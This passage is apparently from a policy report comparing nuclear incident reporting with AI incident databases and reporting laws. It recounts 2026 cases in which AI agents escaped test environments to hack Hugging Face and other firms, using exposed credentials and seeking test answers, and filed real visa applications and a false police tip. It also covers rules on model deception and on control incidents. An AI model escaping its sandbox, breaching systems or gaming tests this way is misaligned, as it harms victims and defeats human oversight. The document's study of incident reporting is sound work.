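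IAEA staff found that the damage was worse, with a hole about six metres across and damage to both the outer and inner skins, according to SocPortal's *Grossi says what is happening at Chernobyl after Russian Federation strike*. Three days after the strike, the plant acknowledged that the damage had compromised the shelter's safety limits and operating conditions (Chornobyl NPP's *Information on the status of mitigation of damage* (2025)). Grossi called it "clearly a very serious incident".

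The public heard about the strike within hours and got corrections within days, but again the published accounts give no INES level. If a maintenance crane had made the same hole, Ukraine could have rated the event for the loss of a safeguard, even though no radioactive material escaped. The exclusion may therefore have deprived the public of a useful measure of the damage.

Ukraine blamed Russia for the drone strike on the Chernobyl plant, and Russia denied it, according to Wikipedia's *Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant drone strike*. If officials had needed both governments to agree on the cause before informing the public, they would still have been waiting long after firefighters put out the fire.

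### Warning people before the cause is known

In the first hours of an emergency, officials often know what has happened but not why. Mexico's regulator knew that armed men had taken a truck, but not whether the men knew what was in it. Staff at Doel saw the oil level falling before anyone found the open valve. If accidents must be reported to a public system and malicious acts to a confidential one, officials can't yet tell which to use. They also can't put off reporting until they know why it happened. The Mexican source was lying unshielded in the open about a day after the theft, and the Doel saboteur had still not been identified after seven years.

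The IAEA's emergency standards avoid this problem because they apply "irrespective of the initiator of the emergency", whether it is a natural disaster, a human error, a technical fault or a security event. Officials warn people according to the danger and can sort events by cause later, when they decide who should investigate and which details to withhold.

Some people need to know about a suspected attack immediately. No outsider had got into Doel, so whoever opened the valve might still have been coming to work there. Managers had to consider restricting access to sensitive equipment long before the police could prove anything. But they could act on a suspicion without keeping the event secret. Electrabel went to the police and publicly confirmed the sabotage within ten days. In Mexico, the regulator alerted counter-terrorism officials and regional governments on the same day, so neither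 had to wait for the other.

The authorities had little chance of keeping these cases quiet. People fell ill in Goiânia, Belgium lost half its nuclear generating capacity, and people around the world were following the war in Ukraine. The source that disappeared in Basra left no such visible signs, and the public did not hear about it for three months.

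## AI incident databases and reporting laws, 2018 to mid-2026

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents also comes from events with visible effects. In 2018 the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor began collecting press reports of AI incidents with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies. He modeled the collection on aviation's records of past accidents and computer security's shared list of known software vulnerabilities. In his 2020 paper introducing the AI Incident Database, he argued that companies kept repeating mistakes because the industry had no collective memory. The database opened to the public that November.

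An entry must describe an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. Editors group articles about the same incident, so dozens of articles about the woman an Uber test car killed in Arizona in March 2018 belong to a single entry. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry is weaker evidence than an ITDB report, which a government has confirmed. But readers can open the articles and judge the evidence, which they can't do with the ITDB.

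The database puts accidents, such as a car failing to brake, in the same list as crimes, such as a scammer cloning a relative's voice.

A database built from press reports can include only incidents that journalists hear about, and a company that discovers an unauthorized copy of its model weights has no reason to tell them. The James Martin Center's nuclear database had the same weakness, but it could also draw on public reports that some countries require. For AI, such reports existed only in a few fields, such as self-driving cars.

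The OECD, whose Nuclear Energy Agency helped create INES, has tried to make AI records comparable. Since 2023, its AI Incidents Monitor has used software to find incidents in news from around the world. In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a form with 29 items, seven of which are compulsory for anyone who uses it. The items cover what happened, who was harmed, the industry and the AI system. The OECD calls an event that did harm an "incident" and one that plausibly could have done harm a "hazard", so near misses can be recorded too.

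No country has to use the form, but it could still spread through national law, since the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* mentions alignment with the framework as an aim of the EU's own reporting rules. A completed form gives officials and researchers a description of the incident, rather than giving the public a single number as an INES rating does.

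### Restricted sharing between companies

In October 2024 MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started a scheme for sharing reports of attacks on AI systems and failures of AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report. MITRE removes identifying details and shares it with a group of trusted contributors. An organisation that submits an incident can be considered for membership, which gives companies a reason to contribute. MITRE already ran a similar exchange of safety data for US aviation.

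The developers of the most advanced models have their own arrangement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member firms, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to exchange information about risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists three categories of information that it covers:

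- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could do large-scale harm to society

A trick that bypasses the safeguards on several companies' models would fall in the first category, an attempt to steal weights in the second, and a model's unexpected skill at designing pathogens in the third. The agreement therefore covers safety as well as security, like the restricted reports that nuclear engineers exchange about equipment faults.

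This kind of sharing suits problems like the faulty alarm that several nuclear plants have bought. If one developer finds a weakness that its competitors' models share, it can warn them without telling attackers. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the firms use the agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether the members have exchanged one warning or hundreds, whereas the ITDB at least publishes yearly totals. The group also has no regulator to notice if a firm ignores a warning.

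### Three state laws with one definition

California, New York and Illinois have made some reports compulsory. Their laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copy its definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word. Any of these events qualifies:

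- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

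A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

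None of the three laws requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft leads to a death or an injury. That harm might happen months later in another country, and the developer might never learn that the stolen copy was involved.

The same threshold applies to loss of control. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers, the developer must report it only if someone is injured, the damage reaches the catastrophic level, or the agent deceived its developer in the way the laws describe.

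Misuse has no category of its own, so a developer must report it only if it causes catastrophic harm or follows a theft of the weights or loss of control that causes injury. On the natural reading of the definition, if a customer used a model's advice to make a poison and killed 30 people, the developer would not have to report it, because the threshold is more than 50 people. By contrast, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, though the rules mainly concern unlawful content.

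All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has been hurt, so the 24-hour rule can't guarantee a warning before the first injury.

Nuclear officials take the opposite approach to stolen radioactive sources. They rate a missing source on INES by how badly it could injure someone, and they can report a theft to the ITDB even if it harmed nobody. Both systems cover missing sources because a missing source may hurt someone later.

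### The threshold New York dropped

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered a theft of model weights that harmed nobody. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "safety incident" to include theft, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of the weights, unauthorised use of a model, a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of controls. To qualify, an event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

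An amending act then replaced that text with the present one, as a bill published by the New York State Senate shows. The act also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million, or $30 million for later violations.

One argument for the narrower definition is that a developer can usually tell whether someone has been injured, while lawyers could disagree about whether an event shows an "increased risk" of a disaster. Another is that a vague duty might overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. But the current laws already require developers to judge risk when a model deceives them, where the test is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The states could have used the same test for a theft.

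SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. The difference has little effect, because that chapter uses the term only to decide which employees the law protects. An employee whose job is to assess such thefts can be protected as a whistleblower even though the company has no duty to report them.

### Europe's two sets of rules

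The EU's AI Act has separate duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to essential services. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that their providers must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products are safe. In the amended text of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

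- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident can therefore qualify even if nobody is killed or injured. For example, a hiring system that unlawfully rejects older applicants could need a report. The definition does not mention model weights or loss of control, so an incident involving either would count only if it caused a harm that the definition covers. A near miss would not count. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, whereas developers reporting under the three state laws must say whether an incident came from their own internal use of a model.

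The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of serious-incident reports, because authorities can use them to spot harmful patterns, and also mentions accountability. Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first, much as countries can give a provisional INES rating.

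The Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026 after a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those dates, even if it formally took effect in August 2026.

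Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Most of the leading US developers signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta refused.

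The code is the only one of these current rules that expressly covers a theft of weights in which nobody is hurt. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which an intruder or the model itself copies the model's weights. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code has no separate entry for loss of control, but a model that escaped with its own weights would fall under the five-day rule. Misuse must be reported if it leads to one of the listed harms.

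The code also requires a much fuller account than California's form. According to the Future of Life Institute, a report must include the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must update it every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. That is enough to alert an official but may be too little for another developer to learn from. A US nuclear operator must explain the cause of a reportable event in its written report.

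### The rules side by side

The table gives the ordinary deadlines. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies in all three states as well.

| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Access for the public | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No right to individual reports. Combined figures go to the legislature and governor every year from 2027. | January 2026 |
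| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No right to individual reports. Combined figures go to the governor and legislative leaders every year from 2028. | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | No right to individual reports. Combined figures go to the legislature and governor by January 2029, then every year. | January 2027 |
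| EU, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | No provision for publishing individual reports | August 2026 in general, with the high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 and the code of practice | 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No provision for publishing individual reports | August 2025 |

New York gives developers a fifth as much time as California does to report an incident, and that period can start before the developer is certain one occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). In California, a developer still investigating whether its model deceived anyone could argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident.

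Unlike INES and the ITDB, the state laws require reporting. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for a repeated violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but do not face that fine if they fail to.

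### Who may read the reports

The state laws put theft of model weights, a security matter, in the same legal category as loss of control, which is closer to an accident. Developers report both to the same office on the same terms. The NRC also receives both kinds of report from US nuclear plants, but it publishes most safety reports and restricts access to the security ones.

The three states restrict access to all of these reports. In California, reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The California Legislature reasoned that publishing a report "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." That is a good reason to withhold an account of how thieves got into a company's network, but a weaker reason to withhold a report of an old accident that the developer has since fixed, and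 the exemption has no time limit.

The exemption lets California's emergency office refuse a request for a report, but it does not expressly forbid the office to publish one. A developer can also publish its own account. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Those recipients may get a redacted version, according to CalMatters (2025).

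People can read about a developer's plans more easily than about its incidents. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits, with a redacted copy of each audit report made public. The auditors must check whether the developer complies with its framework, which covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The public might therefore learn that a developer's incident procedures are poor without learning about any particular incident.

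Some AI companies voluntarily publish reports of malicious acts, which governments usually exchange in confidence in the nuclear field. The Future of Life Institute lists reports by OpenAI since February 2024 and by Anthropic since March 2025 about people who misused their models. OpenAI's reports name groups linked to governments, describe their methods and count the accounts it has banned. However, the companies choose which cases to publish, and a report about criminals a company has caught is better publicity than one about a theft it failed to stop. The law also lets officials keep reports of AI accidents confidential, whereas the public hears about nuclear accidents.

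None of the state laws creates a channel for sending one developer's report to the others. Nuclear operators can learn from faults at foreign plants through a system closed to the public, so reports can be kept confidential and still be shared this way. For now, AI developers have to rely on the MITRE scheme and the Frontier Model Forum, both of which are voluntary.

The states may also have trouble sharing reports with each other. New York's office can send reports to other government bodies, but California's list of permitted recipients does not clearly include other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. That would give state officials something like the ITDB's restricted website.

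### What the yearly figures will show

The yearly reports in all three states must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Illinois law requires only that the agency send its report to the legislature and the governor, though Morrison Foerster calls the report public. The other two laws are similar. Reports to a legislature usually become public, but none of the three laws requires that these be made public.

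The figures may be even less informative than the ITDB's factsheets. Few companies train frontier models, so any detail about an incident could identify the developer, and officials may have to remove most of it. The definition is also so narrow that a year's total could easily be zero. A zero would mean only that developers had reported no qualifying incidents, which exclude thefts without injuries and cases where agents escaped and did moderate damage.

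California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. If such a rule were adopted, California's emergency office could stop receiving reports, because the state does not require that copies be sent to it. New York does.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven other authors, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a way of producing evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on developers to manage the risks and disclose what they find, and lets the government check their claims.

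The report describes how officials triage incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its authors now works for the emergency office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

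If SB 53 is meant to collect evidence, its injury threshold is a serious weakness. The valve error at Cattenom hurt nobody but revealed that the plant's test calculations were wrong. An AI developer usually wouldn't have to report a comparable near miss, so better triage of submitted reports wouldn't help.

California's government has since proposed expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced these recommendations on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments. Under SB 53, the state's technology department must review some definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have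 to take up the injury threshold without waiting for that review.

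## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

The best documented of the escapes behind California's proposals took place in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the test answers in its private data. They took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

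Over the next four months, the public learned of similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The news came from a victim, the developers and journalists, often weeks or months after the incidents.

### Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July and were active there until Monday. The company found and stopped the intrusion that week and published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. By then it had closed the weaknesses that let the agents in and told law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model was involved or who was responsible. It was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

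OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, where agents had been tampering since 9 July. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI writes in its technical report that this match suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident. Comparing both companies' records proved it, much as investigators in the 1990s linked the smuggled uranium found in Prague to a sample seized in Germany.

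On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release.

The delay drew criticism. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) covered a report about it. By OpenAI's account, it didn't know about the incident for nearly all of that time, and it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. If so, the delay is more excusable than if OpenAI had kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, but its monitoring missed its own agents' activity for nearly ten days. The state laws start their deadlines when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a shorter deadline would have done little to help Hugging Face.

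OpenAI's first statement also gave a misleading impression. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". The later technical report showed that the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and that staff saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, four days after Hugging Face had published its notice.

The disclosures became more detailed over time. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Readers had a detailed account about six weeks after the intrusion, whereas the IAEA's report on the stolen cobalt in Mexico took almost nine years.

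METR and Redwood Research say that three of their staff spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat, so their analysis can't confirm when OpenAI realised what had happened. But it gives the public a second opinion on what the agents did, which nobody outside government can get for an incident in the ITDB.

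OpenAI withheld some details. Its technical report explains how the agents used an account at one affected service, but refers to the service only as "Organization 1". Readers can learn from the case without knowing the company's name.

### The other incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had hacked into three companies. The timing suggests that one company's public account can lead another to look for the same problem in its own records, though Anthropic might have found the intrusions anyway.

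*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two incidents of a different kind that Anthropic disclosed in October. In the first, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In the second, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

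OpenAI's handling of an intrusion in Australia was worse. One of its agents breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. INES and the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems avoid such delays by allowing provisional reports.

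Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, after waiting nearly two months.

The table sets out the timing of each incident in 2026. Dashes mark details that are unclear.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer noticed | Told privately | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
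| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, by Hugging Face. Hugging Face on 20 July, by OpenAI. | 16 July, from Hugging Face. OpenAI named its models on 21 July. |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | – | A month before OpenAI told the government | The Australian government | By 23 September, from press reports |
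| Claude at three companies | During cybersecurity tests | – | – | By 18 August, from Anthropic |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | The police, in early October | October, from Anthropic |
| 20 visa applications | May and August | – | The US government, by Anthropic | October, from Anthropic |
| Gemini at three companies | During an outside laboratory's test | – | – | By 30 November, from Google after a newspaper's question |

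The delays arose at different stages and need different remedies. In Philadelphia, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the problem, so better monitoring would have helped most. In Australia, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not pass the news on, and a duty to notify victims could fix that. In the Gemini case, the public found out only after a journalist asked.

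The false tip also shows why the amount of damage to computers is a poor guide to who needs a warning. Sending the tip required no intrusion, but police who receive a homicide report may send officers to investigate, so they need to know quickly that it came from a malfunctioning test.

### California and the European Union

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the Hugging Face case did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The decision follows from the law's narrow definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

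Fischer and Presta found that, by 30 November, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition that the three states share. If California's first yearly report counts only incidents that met it, the total for 2026 could therefore be zero. That would not be a sign of safety, because the public learned of at least eight break-ins by AI agents that year.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. This is the only case here in which a regulator has publicly challenged a developer's account, and the office could do so because it had a report to examine.

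It is unclear whether OpenAI had to send that report. Nobody died, and the break-in did not disrupt critical infrastructure or clearly cause any of the other serious harms that the AI Act lists. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding. If this legal doubt leads developers to think that a voluntary report invites an investigation while silence carries little risk, some of them will not report.

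### General laws on hacking and data

Other US laws left large gaps. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information a breach has exposed, and some federal laws require the same of businesses such as hospitals and banks. But Merken and Scarcella point out that a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no investor, consumer or personal data is affected.

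Most of the reported intrusions exposed no personal data, and the visa applications and the false tip would not obviously trigger these laws either. Criminal law also fits poorly because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have to find a person with that intent or argue that the company had been reckless.

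A bill proposed in Congress to fill this gap would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unlike the state laws, it would cover behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators were also considering a general duty for AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. That duty would give companies a reason to prevent incidents, but would not by itself require them to report any that occurred.

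### The White House's demand

In early October, soon after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

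The demand was much broader than the state laws because it had no injury threshold, but it had much less legal force. Nearly two months later, Fischer and Presta could still find no federal statute that clearly required companies to report escapes. The companies have strong reasons to cooperate with a government that can regulate them and buy their products, but the demand didn't define "incident", so each company has to decide what counts as one.

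A defence official's involvement also suggests that the reports may be restricted, as ITDB reports are. Restriction would be more appropriate for a report of an attempted theft of model weights than for a report of a model filling in the wrong form.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

On 16 October, the day after that meeting, three federal agencies published a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following the administration's vocabulary.

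The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit, such as a ban on using the internet, or implicit in the task, but they must serve to define the task or keep humans in charge. An event counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

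An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. OpenAI had told its agents to find and exploit weaknesses, but only within a hacking test. Breaking into Hugging Face was outside the task's intended scope, so it was uninstructed even though the agents had been assigned to hack.

The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which is mainly an event that threatens, without lawful authority, the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information or a computer system. They class an event as a control incident if an AI system is its *source*, and as a cybersecurity incident if its *target* is a computer system or information. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's systems were the target.

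The guidance does not count actions caused by an attacker's instructions as control incidents. If a criminal hides a command on a web page telling an agent to send out private files, and the agent reads it and obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The loss of the files would still be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies apply the same rule to a model that somebody has deliberately built to misbehave when it receives a signal.

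Applied to particular events, the definitions give these results.

| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An agent obeys a criminal's hidden command to leak files | No | Yes |
| Claude submits visa applications on a live website | Yes | Arguable |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |

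The false visa applications could arguably count as a cybersecurity incident because the federal definition also includes violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. A flood of such applications might break a website's rules without threatening its security. The definitions are therefore less clear-cut than the contrast between source and target suggests.

Whether a nuclear event is classed as a safety event or a security incident depends mainly on whether a person meant to do wrong. Under the federal guidance, the test for AI agents is whether anybody told the agent to do what it did, so investigators don't have to decide what the agent intended. But they still need the agent's records to find out, and a victim usually doesn't have them. Hugging Face could recognise a cybersecurity incident immediately because its own systems were the target, but when it published its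 notice, it assumed that an attacker was directing the agents. Only OpenAI could establish that there had also been a control incident, and that took until 20 July.

The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that tries to bypass an access restriction and fails could qualify. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor a near miss has to have hurt anyone to count under the guidance, which therefore covers much of what the state laws leave out.

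A press release by the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on this summary might not report an agent that switched off its monitoring inside a test laboratory, even though that could be a control incident under the guidance.

There is also no agreed threshold for how severe an incident has to be. The guidance asks each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and lists severity scores as an area for future work. As long as each company uses its own scale, one developer may rate an incident "serious" that another would rate "minor". Regulators had the same problem with nuclear events before INES.

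### Three groups to tell

Three of the ten practices concern reporting.

The first is to coordinate with affected parties. In the Hugging Face case, these would include Hugging Face, the four other services whose accounts the agents entered, and the maker of the software the agents used to reach the internet. OpenAI did contact the software's maker about the flaws the agents had found, so that the maker could protect its other customers.

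The second is to notify the government. According to Hoefer, the guidance gives companies ways to tell the three agencies that published it about both incidents and near misses. The Super Intelligence Force's separate process is meant to cover a wider range of events, including hacks of AI companies and users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A theft of model weights would belong mainly in that process, while an event like the Hugging Face break-in could belong in both.

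The third is to share information publicly, which the guidance treats as a normal part of handling a control incident. But the state laws let officials keep reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

The reports could contain much useful detail, because companies following the guidance would also preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Hoefer thinks a collection of such reports would show which controls keep failing and which alarming events rarely lead to harm.

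The guidance distinguishes two kinds of event but doesn't create separate reporting systems for them. NIST had already considered them together in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, at a workshop of more than 400 participants on managing AI incidents. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST lists sharing incident information as an area for further work.

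### What victims need

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves the victims of AI agents dangerously exposed. The incidents of 2026 give this criticism some force. The developers were late to notify both the Philadelphia police and the Australian government, and a voluntary practice might not have made them do so sooner.

Victims also need help before anyone knows which developer is involved. Under the guidance, developers should create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. But in the first days Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it had no reason to call OpenAI. A person who finds an unmarked radioactive source can report it to the national regulator without knowing who owns it, and the regulator can start looking for the owner. An equivalent office for AI could ask every major developer to check its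 records for the victim's name.

Hugging Face had another problem that a reporting rule would not solve. It tried to analyse the attack using commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. That kind of access would be useful to a victim on the first day, before it knows who was responsible.

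The criticism is less fair about the guidance's priorities, since the guidance lists coordinating with affected parties ahead of notifying the government. The guidance's main weakness is that a developer can ignore this practice without penalty.

### The cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. These findings were more dangerous to publish than any of the incidents above. The companies told the US government first, and their public statement neither names the affected algorithms nor explains the methods.

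This was not an incident of either kind in the federal guidance, because nobody had stolen or attacked anything and the models had not escaped. But the companies faced the same choice about whom to tell. A detailed account would help criminals and spies attack systems that a vast number of organisations still use and will need months or years to replace. Nuclear regulators have a similar reason to withhold a report when many plants share a weakness, but the reason is much stronger here.

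People could still act on the outline. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

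The public could not check the findings, but the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The confirmation gave outsiders a better reason to believe the announcement than the companies' word alone, without revealing the methods.

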